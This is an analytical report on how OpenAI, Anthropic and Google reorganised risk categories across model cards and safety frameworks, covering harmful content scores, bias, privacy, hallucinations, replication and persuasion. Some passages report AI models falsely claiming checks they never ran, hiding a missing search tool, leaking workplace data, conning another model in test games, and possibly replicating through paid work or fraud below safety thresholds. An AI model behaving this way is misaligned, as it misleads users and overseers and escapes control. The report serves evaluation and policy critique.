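OpenAI had good reasons to divide Model autonomy into AI research and replication. Testing whether a model can fix research bugs doesn't show whether it could keep itself running on rented servers, and the two abilities could cause harm in different ways. Separate headings show which ability has improved. They also let OpenAI define a High level for AI research without defining one for replication.

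The argument for demoting replication and long-range autonomy is weaker, because OpenAI could have split the autonomy category and still tracked all three parts. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its levels were speculative, so the old Critical threshold for replication may have been little more than a guess. But without that threshold, no test result on replication automatically stops development, and OpenAI's promise to publish results no longer covers replication.

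How much protection this removed depends on how a model would replicate. If it broke into other computers, the cybersecurity thresholds would probably apply. The change leaves a gap for a model that supports itself through paid work or ordinary fraud and scores below High in every Tracked Category. The listed responses for Long-range Autonomy and Undermining Safeguards would not apply either, because they require a High or Critical rating in another category. Astra does not fall into this gap, because it is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, but a future model that is weaker in those fields and good at running a business could.

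Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness shows that a developer can attach duties to a risk before deciding how to measure it. OpenAI could have set a similar provisional threshold for replication in 2025. A year later it introduced somewhat similar tiers for loss of control, but they still do not name replication.

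## Harmful content, bias, privacy and false statements: which were merged

OpenAI kept every part of autonomy in its safety framework when it split that category, but four other GPT-4 headings never entered a framework: "Harmful content", "Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service", "Privacy" and "Hallucinations". OpenAI could therefore rearrange these four from one card to the next without changing any release threshold, and often did.

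"Harmful content" expanded into a table of scores that had thirteen rows by late 2025, including one on personal data. The bias section narrowed to a single test of how a model responds to men's and women's names, and was then removed. The name "Hallucinations" stayed the same, but the GPT-4o card had no section on them.

| GPT-4 heading, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | GPT-5 series, November 2025 to May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
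|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Sections on disallowed content and on erotic and violent speech | A table of disallowed content | "Safe Completions" |
| Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service | Tests of accents, inferences about speakers, and African languages | One fairness test | No section |
| Privacy | Speaker identification | A row on personal data in 2025, missing from two tables of 2026 | No section; tests of data leaks under "Alignment" |
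| Hallucinations | No section | Own section in May 2026 | Own section |

Some headings may be missing from the GPT-4o column only because OpenAI had nothing new to report under them. That card is mainly about speech, and in it OpenAI reported that the model's text and image abilities added no risks beyond those in earlier cards.

### Five kinds of harmful content

In 2023, OpenAI defined harmful content as content that breaks its policies or may harm individuals, groups or society. Harm often depends on how someone uses a text, so the company focused on content that could do damage in any setting. It built automatic tests for subjects such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and used classifiers and people to judge the model's answers. It also published seven dangerous requests with answers from the early and launch versions of the model. The launch version refused six, but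 when asked for an antisemitic message that Twitter would not take down, it wrote a sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism.

The table matches the five kinds of harmful content to the rows in later cards. Some matches are loose. For example, extremist propaganda could go with hateful content as easily as with planning attacks.

| GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 |
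|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or encouragement for self-harm | Self-harm instructions | Self-harm intent; self-harm instructions | Self-harm |
| Graphic erotic or violent material | Sexual (illegal); sexual (minors) | Sexual; sexual (minors); violence | Sexual; sexual (minors); gore |
| Harassing, demeaning and hateful content | None | Harassment; hate | Hate |
| Content useful for planning attacks or violence | Illicit (violent); extremist propaganda | Illicit (violent); extremism | Violent illicit behavior; extremism |
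| Instructions for finding illegal content | Illicit (non-violent) | Illicit (non-violent) | Nonviolent illicit behavior |
| Not among the five | None | Personal data; mental health; emotional reliance | None |
| **Number of rows** | 6 | 13 | 8 |

In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI gave an overall score and separate scores for the six categories it considered most severe. Hate and harassment were not among them, so a change in those areas could show up only in the overall score. The card also contains two different sets of overall scores. In the main text, the model gave safe answers in 95% of text tests and 93% of audio tests, but in an appendix the figures are 99% and 100%. OpenAI described both sets as coming from existing text tests converted to speech and did not explain the difference.

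The same tests also measured overrefusal, or turning down harmless requests. According to the main body of the system card, GPT-4o avoided this 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. These figures matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

### From Standard evaluations to Production Benchmarks

By August 2024, GPT-4o's audio answers already scored 100% in four of the six severe categories. A test is saturated when models score this high. Evaluators can still use it to detect a sharp decline, but not to tell which of two good models is safer.

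OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported a second, harder set of "challenge" tests alongside the standard one. OpenAI introduced another set, the Production Benchmarks, with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It said that recent models were close to perfect on the Standard evaluation, which "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes", and that it planned to stop publishing that evaluation.

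The new set contains multilingual conversations modelled on real use. Most run over many turns, and the harmful request is less obvious than in the older tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that the company built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Error rates on the set are therefore much higher than in ordinary use.

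OpenAI briefly published both sets of results, so the effect of the change can be seen. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares two models with downloadable weights against OpenAI's o4-mini. On the older Standard evaluation, the new models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini. The Production Benchmarks showed differences in both directions that the older test had missed. The new models tended to do significantly better than o4-mini, although the smaller one did worse on violent illicit requests.

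OpenAI had good reason to replace the tests, but the new scores look much worse than the old ones. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 97% on non-violent illicit requests in text. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 70% on the category of the same name in the new set. Most of that drop probably comes from the harder conversations, but measuring how much would require running both models on the same test.

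Choosing prompts that earlier models failed can also make a new model look better than it is. If the old model fails one set of difficult conversations and the new model fails a different set of the same size, a test built only from the old model's failures will show a large improvement, even though the two are equally safe. Several scores have since fallen despite this effect, but it is still a reason to be suspicious of small gains.

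### From thirteen rows to eight

OpenAI added rows before it removed them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced tests on sensitive conversations, and the GPT-5.1 table a few weeks later included mental health and emotional reliance. The separate mental health row was immediately useful because it showed that GPT-5 Instant's score rose from 25.1% for the August version to 94.4% for the October version, a change that an overall average would have obscured.

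The table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has five fewer rows. OpenAI combined the two self-harm rows, merged harassment into hate, and moved mental health and emotional reliance to a separate table of simulated conversations, in which the simulated user responds to what the model writes. Personal data was the only category it dropped without a replacement. The simulated conversations may also be becoming less useful for comparing models, since GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant all scored at least 99.9% on mental health.

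OpenAI merged hate and harassment to remove overlap. Abuse aimed at someone's religion is both, so a test with separate categories might count the same weakness twice. The drawback is that readers see only one score, even though a model could get worse at refusing to help bully a former colleague, for example, while barely changing on hate. In November 2025, before the merger, OpenAI reported separate declines for GPT-5.1 Thinking, from 81.5% to 74.7% on harassment and from 88.3% to 83.9% on hate.

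The merged score also isn't a continuation of either old score. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 89.7% on hate and 83.6% on harassment in November 2025, but 92.3% on the merged category in May 2026. An average of the two earlier scores can't be higher than both, so something else must have changed, such as the prompts, the grading or the version of the model. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that such details change over time and that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable.

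OpenAI renamed "violence" as "gore" in the same card and said the underlying test had not changed. The new name is better because the category covers graphic or gratuitously gory content, while violent role-play, violent thoughts and help with violence belong under "Violent illicit behavior". The old "violence" row therefore did not measure whether a model would help plan an attack, though readers could have taken it that way.

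The March 2026 card for GPT-5.3 Instant also had eight rows in its table, but OpenAI included biology and left out sexual content involving minors. Two months later it included sexual content involving minors and left out biology, so the number of categories stayed the same although the subjects changed.

OpenAI also reduced its image tests. It tested GPT-5.1 on six categories of requests that combine text and images, and GPT-5.5 Instant on four, dropping illicit requests and attack planning. GPT-5.1 had scored between 98% and 100% on those two, so OpenAI may have dropped them because scores were already near the maximum.

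### How a merged average can rise while safety falls

Merging tests causes the most trouble when a developer publishes only the total. All numbers in the following example are invented. A developer first tests three categories with 100 prompts each, then combines them in a new 300-prompt test with a different mix of categories.

| Invented category | Prompts in the first test | Safe answers | Prompts in the merged test | Safe answers |
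|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95% | 200 | 95% |
| B | 100 | 90% | 80 | 90% |
| C | 100 | 60% | 20 | 40% |
| **Total** | 300 | 81.7% | 300 | 90% |

The model's overall share of safe answers rose from 81.7% (245 answers) in the first test to 90% (270 answers) in the second, even though no category improved and category C fell by 20 points. The overall share rose because C made up only one in fifteen prompts in the second test, down from one in three. With the original mix of prompts, it would have been 75%.

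A second problem is that category C has only 20 prompts. Its fall from 60% to 40% could plausibly be chance, so even a developer that published the separate scores might report no significant change.

The GPT-5.3 Instant card refers to an average that is hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that the model performed better than GPT-5.1 Instant "on average", although it had become worse on disallowed sexual content. But the simple average of the eight published scores is lower for GPT-5.3 Instant (90.5%) than for GPT-5.1 Instant (90.9%). OpenAI may have weighted the categories by their number of prompts. GPT-5.3 Instant had improved from 65.6% to 92.1% on non-violent illicit behavior, so giving that category more weight would reverse the order.

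Readers could notice this only because OpenAI published the eight scores. It did so again for GPT-5.5 Instant and added significance tests. Gore fell from 86.7% to 70.3% and sexual content from 85.7% to 80.6%, and OpenAI marked both declines as statistically significant. Hate fell from 90.4% to 82.7%, a larger drop than for sexual content, but the change was not significant. A smaller set of hate prompts could explain this, but OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each row. The nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that the model's handling of hateful requests stayed the same.

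These scores measure the model without the filters around it. OpenAI applies an additional safeguard meant to keep graphic erotic text from reaching users, so a worse sexual content score doesn't necessarily mean that users see more such text.

### Six new categories for users under 18

While it merged rows for the general public, OpenAI introduced finer ones for teenagers. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports six categories for users under 18:

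- sexual content
- emotional reliance
- eating disorders
- gore
- self-harm
- age-restricted goods and services, together with dangerous challenges and activities

Sexual content, gore and self-harm also had rows in the general table for GPT-5.5 Instant. Eating disorders and age-restricted goods had no rows there. Astra improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol in these two areas, which a single score for teenage safety would have hidden.

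OpenAI separates these categories because it sets stricter limits for teenagers in some areas. For example, an answer about alcohol can be acceptable for an adult but not for a fourteen-year-old. OpenAI also ran the teenage tests with its protections for minors in place, but ran the general benchmarks without system-level safeguards. The teenage and general self-harm scores therefore reflect different test conditions as well as different ages.

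The Astra card also divides its tests by situation. One set covers agents that take actions, where refusing at the end doesn't help if the model has already done the harmful thing. Another covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. Harmful content has fewer rows than in 2023 but is broader in one respect, because OpenAI now examines longer exchanges and actions as well as individual answers.

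### Bias: from three harms to one test

OpenAI tested GPT-4 mainly for stereotypes, but also noted that the model performed worse for speakers of some languages, which can lead to unequal quality of service.

In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI examined quality of service more closely. It tested the model on four sets of questions, using its own preset voices and 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries. The model did slightly but not significantly worse with the more varied voices. OpenAI also worked with outside researchers on five African languages. On grade-school science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 54 percentage points lower in Hausa than in English, while GPT-4o scored less than 20 points lower.

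A third test covered inferences about a speaker. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions such as how intelligent someone sounds, but to answer questions about accents cautiously. The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. OpenAI linked such inferences to stereotyping and unfair distribution of opportunities, so the three tests together touched on every part of the GPT-4 heading, although none had "bias" in its title.

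The GPT-5.5 Instant system card uses the word again, in a section called "Inclusivity", which has only one test. A simulated user gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o grades whether the answers differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o mini had often given biased answers to them. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101 and GPT-5.3 Instant 0.0072, where lower is better, but OpenAI found no statistically meaningful difference.

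The test is useful because its requests are harmless, so refusals cannot fix the problem it measures. It is also much narrower than the heading it replaces, because it compares two groups of names and does not cover race, religion, disability or language. OpenAI's examples of bias in the GPT-4 card included a request for jokes about a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair, and the later test would not detect that kind of weakness.

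The hate row in the content table measures whether a model produces abusive material, so it misses bias that affects people who ask for nothing abusive. In 2023 OpenAI also warned that a model might refuse to write discriminatory content about one group but write it about another. A single hate score wouldn't show this difference unless OpenAI also reported the score by group.

### Privacy: from strangers to the user's own data

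GPT-4's privacy risk was that someone might combine the model with outside data to identify a private person. OpenAI responded by removing personal information from training data where feasible, training the model to reject such requests, building automatic tests and monitoring use. The system card's privacy section has no scores from those tests.

GPT-4o let users ask who is speaking in a recording, which OpenAI treated as a privacy risk and a possible surveillance tool. Its test of this was narrower than the GPT-4 heading but produced figures. The released model correctly refused to identify a voice in 98% of cases, up from 83% in an early version. It complied in 83% of the cases where it should, such as when someone recites a famous speech and asks who wrote it.

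By November 2025, privacy was one of thirteen rows in OpenAI's table, under the label "personal data". GPT-5 Thinking scored 96.6% on it and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 100%. The row was missing from the 2026 tables for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, possibly because the test left little room for improvement. However, OpenAI kept the extremism row, on which both GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 100%.

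The closest evidence for Astra is in tests of office work, which OpenAI placed under "Alignment". The model handles email, messages and sales records, and OpenAI counts how often it discloses data it should have protected. Without instructions about when to ask for approval, Astra disclosed such data in 4.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 14.1%. With those instructions, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, while Astra's showed no clear change, at 4.5%.

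Leaking workplace data is a privacy harm, but it differs from the one considered in 2023. The risk with GPT-4 was that a user would use it to find a stranger, while the risk with Astra is that an agent with access to confidential files will send something to the wrong place. A model could protect an employer's records very well and still help a stalker work out where someone lives. The new tests therefore don't continue the old category, although a full account of privacy would include both.

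### Hallucinations: the same name with a gap in the middle

In 2023 OpenAI distinguished between two kinds of hallucination. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model is told to use only a given text, such as an article to summarise, and adds something that is not in it. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, a larger gain than for open-domain ones.

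The GPT-4o card has no corresponding section. OpenAI mentioned hallucinations when discussing people's tendency to treat the model as human, because a realistic voice might make false statements more convincing. It listed misinformation separately, among other known limitations. Red teamers had got the model to repeat false claims and produce conspiracy theories aloud.

By May 2026 hallucinations again had their own section, in which OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts. The first represented ordinary conversations that depend heavily on facts, the second came from conversations in which users had flagged an error, and the third contained difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access counted false claims and answers with at least one error. OpenAI found significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, especially the last.

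For Astra, OpenAI kept only the conversations that users had flagged. It reported how often the model made any factual error and how often it repeated the error a user had noticed, and Astra did better than Sol on both. The 2023 method was similar in that OpenAI also collected real examples flagged as false. This approach works best for mistakes that people notice. A wrong dose or a made-up court case that convinces the reader may never be included in the test, and such errors could do more harm than obvious ones.

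OpenAI now reports some false statements under "Alignment", as deception. One test counts misleading claims about the model's own work, such as reporting a check it never made. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. Another test gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. Made-up search results and made-up historical dates now appear in different sections, although they may look the same to the user, so a reader who wants to know how far to trust the model's answers needs to read both sections.

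### Fewer content categories at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have tended to give less detail about harmful content. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested requests on many subjects that its usage policy prohibits, but it combined the results into an overall rate of harmless responses for each model. The card covered child safety and bias separately. If Claude had become better at refusing hate speech and worse at refusing help with fraud, the overall rate might not have shown it.

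Anthropic has tested for bias more consistently than OpenAI, using the same public test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, in the cards for Claude 3 and Claude 4. The benchmark tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people from different social groups, sometimes without the facts needed to answer. It covers religion, disability and race as well as gender, so it is broader than OpenAI's test of names. But its questions are multiple-choice, so it reveals less about the stories or advice a model would write. For Claude 3, Anthropic also tested factual accuracy and counted wrong answers separately from "I don't know" responses.

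Google's long 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 had separate parts on policy violations, security and privacy, and representational harms. In the short tables of the Gemini 2.5 model cards, Google instead divided its automatic content-safety scores by format and language, with rows for text, images and multilingual use but none for hate speech or dangerous advice. Google also gave each result as a change from an earlier model. The text row therefore shows whether answers became safer or less safe overall, but not which harm accounts for the change or how often the model still fails.

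## Disinformation and persuasion: a category removed and brought back

Unlike harmful content, bias, privacy and hallucinations, disinformation entered OpenAI's safety framework, in December 2023 under the broader name "Persuasion". OpenAI dropped it in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI listed the risk again in a different document as "Harmful manipulation", a name Google DeepMind had adopted eight months earlier.

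### Propaganda written by GPT-4

Red teamers asked GPT-4 for plans as well as propaganda. Its suggestions for making two factions of a group disagree seemed plausible, and when given personal details about a target, it wrote realistic messages for that person. Preliminary results also suggested that it could write text favouring autocratic governments in several languages. It was especially good at picking up subtle hints about what the user wanted.

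OpenAI published three of the requests it tried: a Facebook comment recruiting for al-Qaeda, a Twitter biography for a white nationalist, and posts telling women in San Francisco that abortion might be unsafe. The early version of GPT-4 complied with all three, and the launch version refused them. These results suggest that the safety training worked on blunt requests. They are weaker evidence of how the model would respond if people running a campaign requested each post as if it were ordinary marketing.

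OpenAI thought that GPT-4's false statements would make it less useful to propagandists when they needed reliable text. But it also warned that large amounts of false text could make people doubt true information, which would help anyone who wanted to dismiss real evidence as fake.

None of these tests measured whether readers changed their minds. The evidence on readers came from published research, which had found that GPT-3's political appeals were nearly as effective as those written by people.

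### Persuasion as a framework category

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework defined persuasion risk as the risk that content from a model convinces people to change their beliefs or act on them. This moved the focus from the sender's intention to the effect on the audience. Unlike disinformation, persuasion doesn't have to mislead, so a model that talked people out of a conspiracy theory could score as highly as one that talked them into it.

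OpenAI based the four risk levels on the kind of human persuasion that a model could make easy. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of work, such as a long conversation with one voter or a polished podcast, but people could use a model to produce anything up to its level of skill with almost no effort.

| Level | What the model can do | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
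| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human content, such as an op-ed or a conversation with a random person | It could help biased journalists, political campaigns and scammers, like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It could be used to control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

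The gap between Medium and High is very wide, since most op-ed writers cannot change opinion across a whole country. OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent". The distinction mattered because a High rating could block a release.

The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* connected the persuasion category to a recent prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. If he was right, persuasion could be one of the first categories to reach Critical.

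### How OpenAI tested persuasion

OpenAI set its risk thresholds for persuasion before it ran the GPT-4o studies. It measured how articles and chatbots based on the model changed people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was in three of twelve cases. OpenAI rated the persuasiveness of the model's text just inside Medium risk.

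For the voice study, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, presumably to avoid influencing one. Participants listened to a recording of GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them, and OpenAI measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's recordings had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. Little of the effect seems to have lasted, since a week later OpenAI reported 0.8% for the AI conversations and -0.72% for the AI recordings. OpenAI rated the voice mode Low.

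OpenAI's next tests no longer measured changes in people's own opinions. The *o1 System Card* (2024) describes one based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Human evaluators graded replies by models and by Reddit users. The score is the chance that a random model reply gets a higher grade than a random human one, so 50% would mean models and humans were equally persuasive. o1 and GPT-4o both scored about 80% to 90%. But the evaluators were judging arguments against someone else's opinion, which is easier than changing one's own.

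In another test, people compared short political messages and chose the more persuasive one. A version of o1 without safety measures won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. The version with safety measures refused to write the messages, so it has no score.

The remaining two tests were games between the tested model and GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays a character who has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, the tested model must get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without revealing what the word is.

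| Model | Tests with people | MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | MakeMeSay: games won | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Changes in political opinion | None reported | None reported | Text Medium, voice Low |
| o1, December 2024 | ChangeMyView (80% to 90%); political messages | 27% | About 20% better than GPT-4o | Medium |
| Deep research, February 2025 | ChangeMyView (80% to 90%) | 36% | 24% | Medium |
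| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | None | 57% | 72% | Medium |

GPT-4.5 received payments most often, but it did not take the most money. OpenAI found that it often asked for only $2 or $3, which made GPT-4o more willing to pay. Deep research, a model that searches the web and writes long reports, took 21% of the money available, more than any other model. It averaged roughly $58 per payment, compared with about $15 for o1.

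OpenAI gave all these models the same overall rating despite very different scores. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* gives some weight to cost, arguing that a propagandist would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. This fits the framework's concern about cheap persuasion, but it means the rating reflected the product as well as the model's skill. None of the tests came close to showing whether a model could influence a whole country.

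In February 2025 OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach, arguing that persuasion in the real world also depends on how someone personalises content, distributes it and presents it over time. The influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. This was a fair criticism of its tests, none of which exposed people to a model's messages over several weeks. OpenAI could have run longer studies, but it removed the category within two months.

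### OpenAI's case for removal

OpenAI gave three reasons for the removal: persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, many of the problems needed a response from society, and other policies covered misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was only part of the company's safety work.

OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the only technical explanation was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion may also have failed the measurability criterion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI who considered persuasion hard to test before release and called the category more "amorphous and ambivalent" than biological weapons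 or cyberattacks. Persuasive ability can also do good, as in research at Cornell and MIT, mentioned in the article, in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's voice study gives some support to the view that the harm is reversible, because the effects had largely disappeared after a week. But each participant had only one session, while the operations that worried OpenAI often relied on repeated exposure. Zvi raised the deeper problem that people may not want to undo persuasion once it has worked on them. A sufficiently persuasive model might convince its users that it was not dangerous.

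The premise is therefore plausible for models at the Medium level but weak for Critical ones. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that a Critical model could be a weapon for controlling states, and it is hard to see why the damage would always be limited or easy to repair.

Even if persuasion failed one of the criteria, OpenAI could have made it a Research Category, as it did with nuclear risk. OpenAI never explained why it did not. Zvi accepted the demotion of nuclear and radiological threats but not the complete removal of persuasion.

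OpenAI's second reason was that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording where media came from, and its support for bills on AI content in Florida and California. Records of where media came from can help people recognise a fake video, but they offer less protection to someone who spends an hour arguing with a chatbot and already knows it is an AI.

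Zvi agreed that society has to deal with many forms of persuasion, but doubted that any social response could cope with a model at the Critical level. OpenAI's treatment of other risks also weakens its argument, because it does not treat the need for public action as a reason not to test. For biological and chemical threats at the Critical level, it promises to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, yet it still tests for them.

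The third reason was that OpenAI already had other ways to deal with misuse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations into misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The anonymous researcher thought it was reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service.

Later evidence gives this argument some support. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT models almost never agreed to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation. But most political propaganda is less extreme and harder to distinguish from legitimate campaigning.

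Investigations usually begin after someone has started to misuse a model, and OpenAI cannot monitor what people do with models on their own computers. It released two models with downloadable weights four months after the removal. Usage rules also don't measure how persuasive a model has become, so they cannot give the early warning that Zvi wanted from a framework.

Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change made him wonder whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of risks just as their models approached them. OpenAI's models had reached Medium, but its published results do not suggest that they were close to High; o1, for example, did not outperform the best human writers.

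Courtney Radsch, a policy researcher, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Her point also applies to OpenAI's earlier tests. The voice study included only people in the United States, and an average effect can hide a much larger one in a vulnerable group.

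In 2025, it was reasonable for OpenAI to treat persuasion less strictly than biological weapons, but it did not make a good case for ending regular tests, especially as it had just acknowledged that the existing ones missed important parts of the risk.

### The return as harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Flynn and colleagues described it as covering models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google had tested for persuasion since its first Gemini models, but the first two versions of its framework had no category for it.

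Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separates two kinds of harm. Process harms occur when a model bypasses a person's ability to reason, even if no other harm follows. Outcome harms are the results, such as financial loss, psychological damage or weaker democracy. Google's framework covers only outcome harms, so it gives little weight to manipulative tactics that fail to influence anyone.

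Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It did not reach Google's early-warning threshold. The summary table gives scores for cybersecurity and situational awareness but describes the manipulation result only in words.

OpenAI brought the category back in May 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework. A year earlier, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament had worried that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice made tests for disinformation voluntary. The final Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which is probably why OpenAI restored the category.

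| | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Persuasion | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Scope | Changing beliefs or actions through model content | Large changes in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference |
| Levels | Four | One, exploratory | None |
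| Main method | Tests before release | Tests before release | Monitoring after release and other safeguards around the model |

OpenAI published four levels of persuasion risk in 2023 and tested several models against them. It nevertheless calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, on the grounds that this is a new area of systemic risk, which may be true in law. The 2026 text refers to "this risk tier" but does not define one.

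OpenAI has restored much of the category's scope but not its tests, tiers or thresholds. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but is still developing a method for manipulation. This makes its promise not to release models with unacceptable risk difficult to apply to manipulation.

Google DeepMind has kept its exploratory level for manipulation, which weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure for a safety framework.

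### Anthropic and tests by outsiders

Anthropic has never had a threshold for persuasion in its safety policy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) lists it among developers whose public documents, such as model cards, mention harmful manipulation or related ideas, but a mention is much less informative than a regular test. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives an overall rate of harmless responses, which does not show how the models handled requests for propaganda.

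Outside tests provide some information about Claude, though they measure something different. Kowal and colleagues found that recent Claude models, like GPT models, almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of the requests without a jailbreak.

This is consistent with Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro was below its early-warning threshold. Google measured how strongly the model could influence people, while Kowal and colleagues measured whether it would try. A model can agree to write propaganda but do it badly, or refuse despite being very good at it. The results do suggest that Google relied less on refusals than its competitors did, which would become more dangerous if Gemini became more persuasive.

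*CogManip* (2026) measures how much manipulation models use in conversation. An AI judge scored 13 models on 15 manipulative strategies in 1,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, had average scores above 30, significantly different from the other nine. More capable models tended to score higher, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, which suggests that training can limit manipulative behaviour in a capable model. The AI judge's scores cannot establish how real people would have reacted.

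### Comparing results across the gap

OpenAI's results from before April 2025 cannot be combined with later results from Google or outside researchers, because they cover different models and measure different things, including changes in opinion, the quality of arguments, success in simulated games and willingness to comply. The change of name from persuasion to manipulation is a smaller obstacle.

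Even OpenAI's earlier results are not fully comparable with one another. OpenAI used GPT-4o as its comparison model but kept updating the version in ChatGPT, and it warned that this could slightly alter the results. For o3-mini, it ran the two persuasion tests that involved people on a nearly finished version and assumed that the findings still applied after further training. These differences may be small, but they make minor changes in the scores hard to interpret.

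OpenAI could partly fill the gap by running its old tests on current models. MakeMePay would be a good one to start with because its code is public, provided researchers could still use the same version of GPT-4o as the victim. A new run would show whether models had become better at that game, but not whether they had become better at influencing voters, so OpenAI would also need to repeat its opinion studies with people.

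OpenAI's 2026 cards do little to fill the gap. The GPT-6 Astra card has no section on persuasion or manipulation, and the table of disallowed content for GPT-5.5 Instant has no row for either. Google has published more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports results for Gemini 3 Pro on manipulative tactics and their effects on people's attitudes and behaviour, in several high-stakes areas and parts of the world. Google DeepMind (2026) says that it bases its manipulation testing on these evaluations. If Google repeats them with the same methods, it could build the continuous record that OpenAI stopped keeping in 2025.

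## Economic effects, acceleration, overreliance and voice: headings without a clear successor

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, its usage policies covered part of the risk. Four other GPT-4 headings are harder to trace: "Economic impacts", "Acceleration", "Interactions with other systems" and "Overreliance". None became a category in OpenAI's frameworks, and none is a heading in the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra.

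### A test for disappearance

A missing heading is weak evidence that a developer has dropped a risk. A stricter test is whether the content is missing from all of the developer's later cards, policies and separate publications. The later content must cover the same harm, so an article on how AI helps small businesses would not count as a successor to a warning about lost jobs.

One matching document shows that a subject survived, but finding none doesn't prove that it disappeared, because companies also do unpublished work. The test also doesn't measure how often a developer reports on a subject, so a single study from 2025 would be enough to pass, even though it couldn't show whether the next model was more harmful.

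| GPT-4 heading | Last OpenAI card to discuss it, as far as the cards show | Where its content went | Part with no evident successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic impacts | GPT-4o, August 2024, as an item in a list | Separate research | Effects on competition between businesses |
| Acceleration | GPT-4, March 2023 | A rule in the Preparedness Framework on rivals' releases | Forecasts of how a launch affects rivals |
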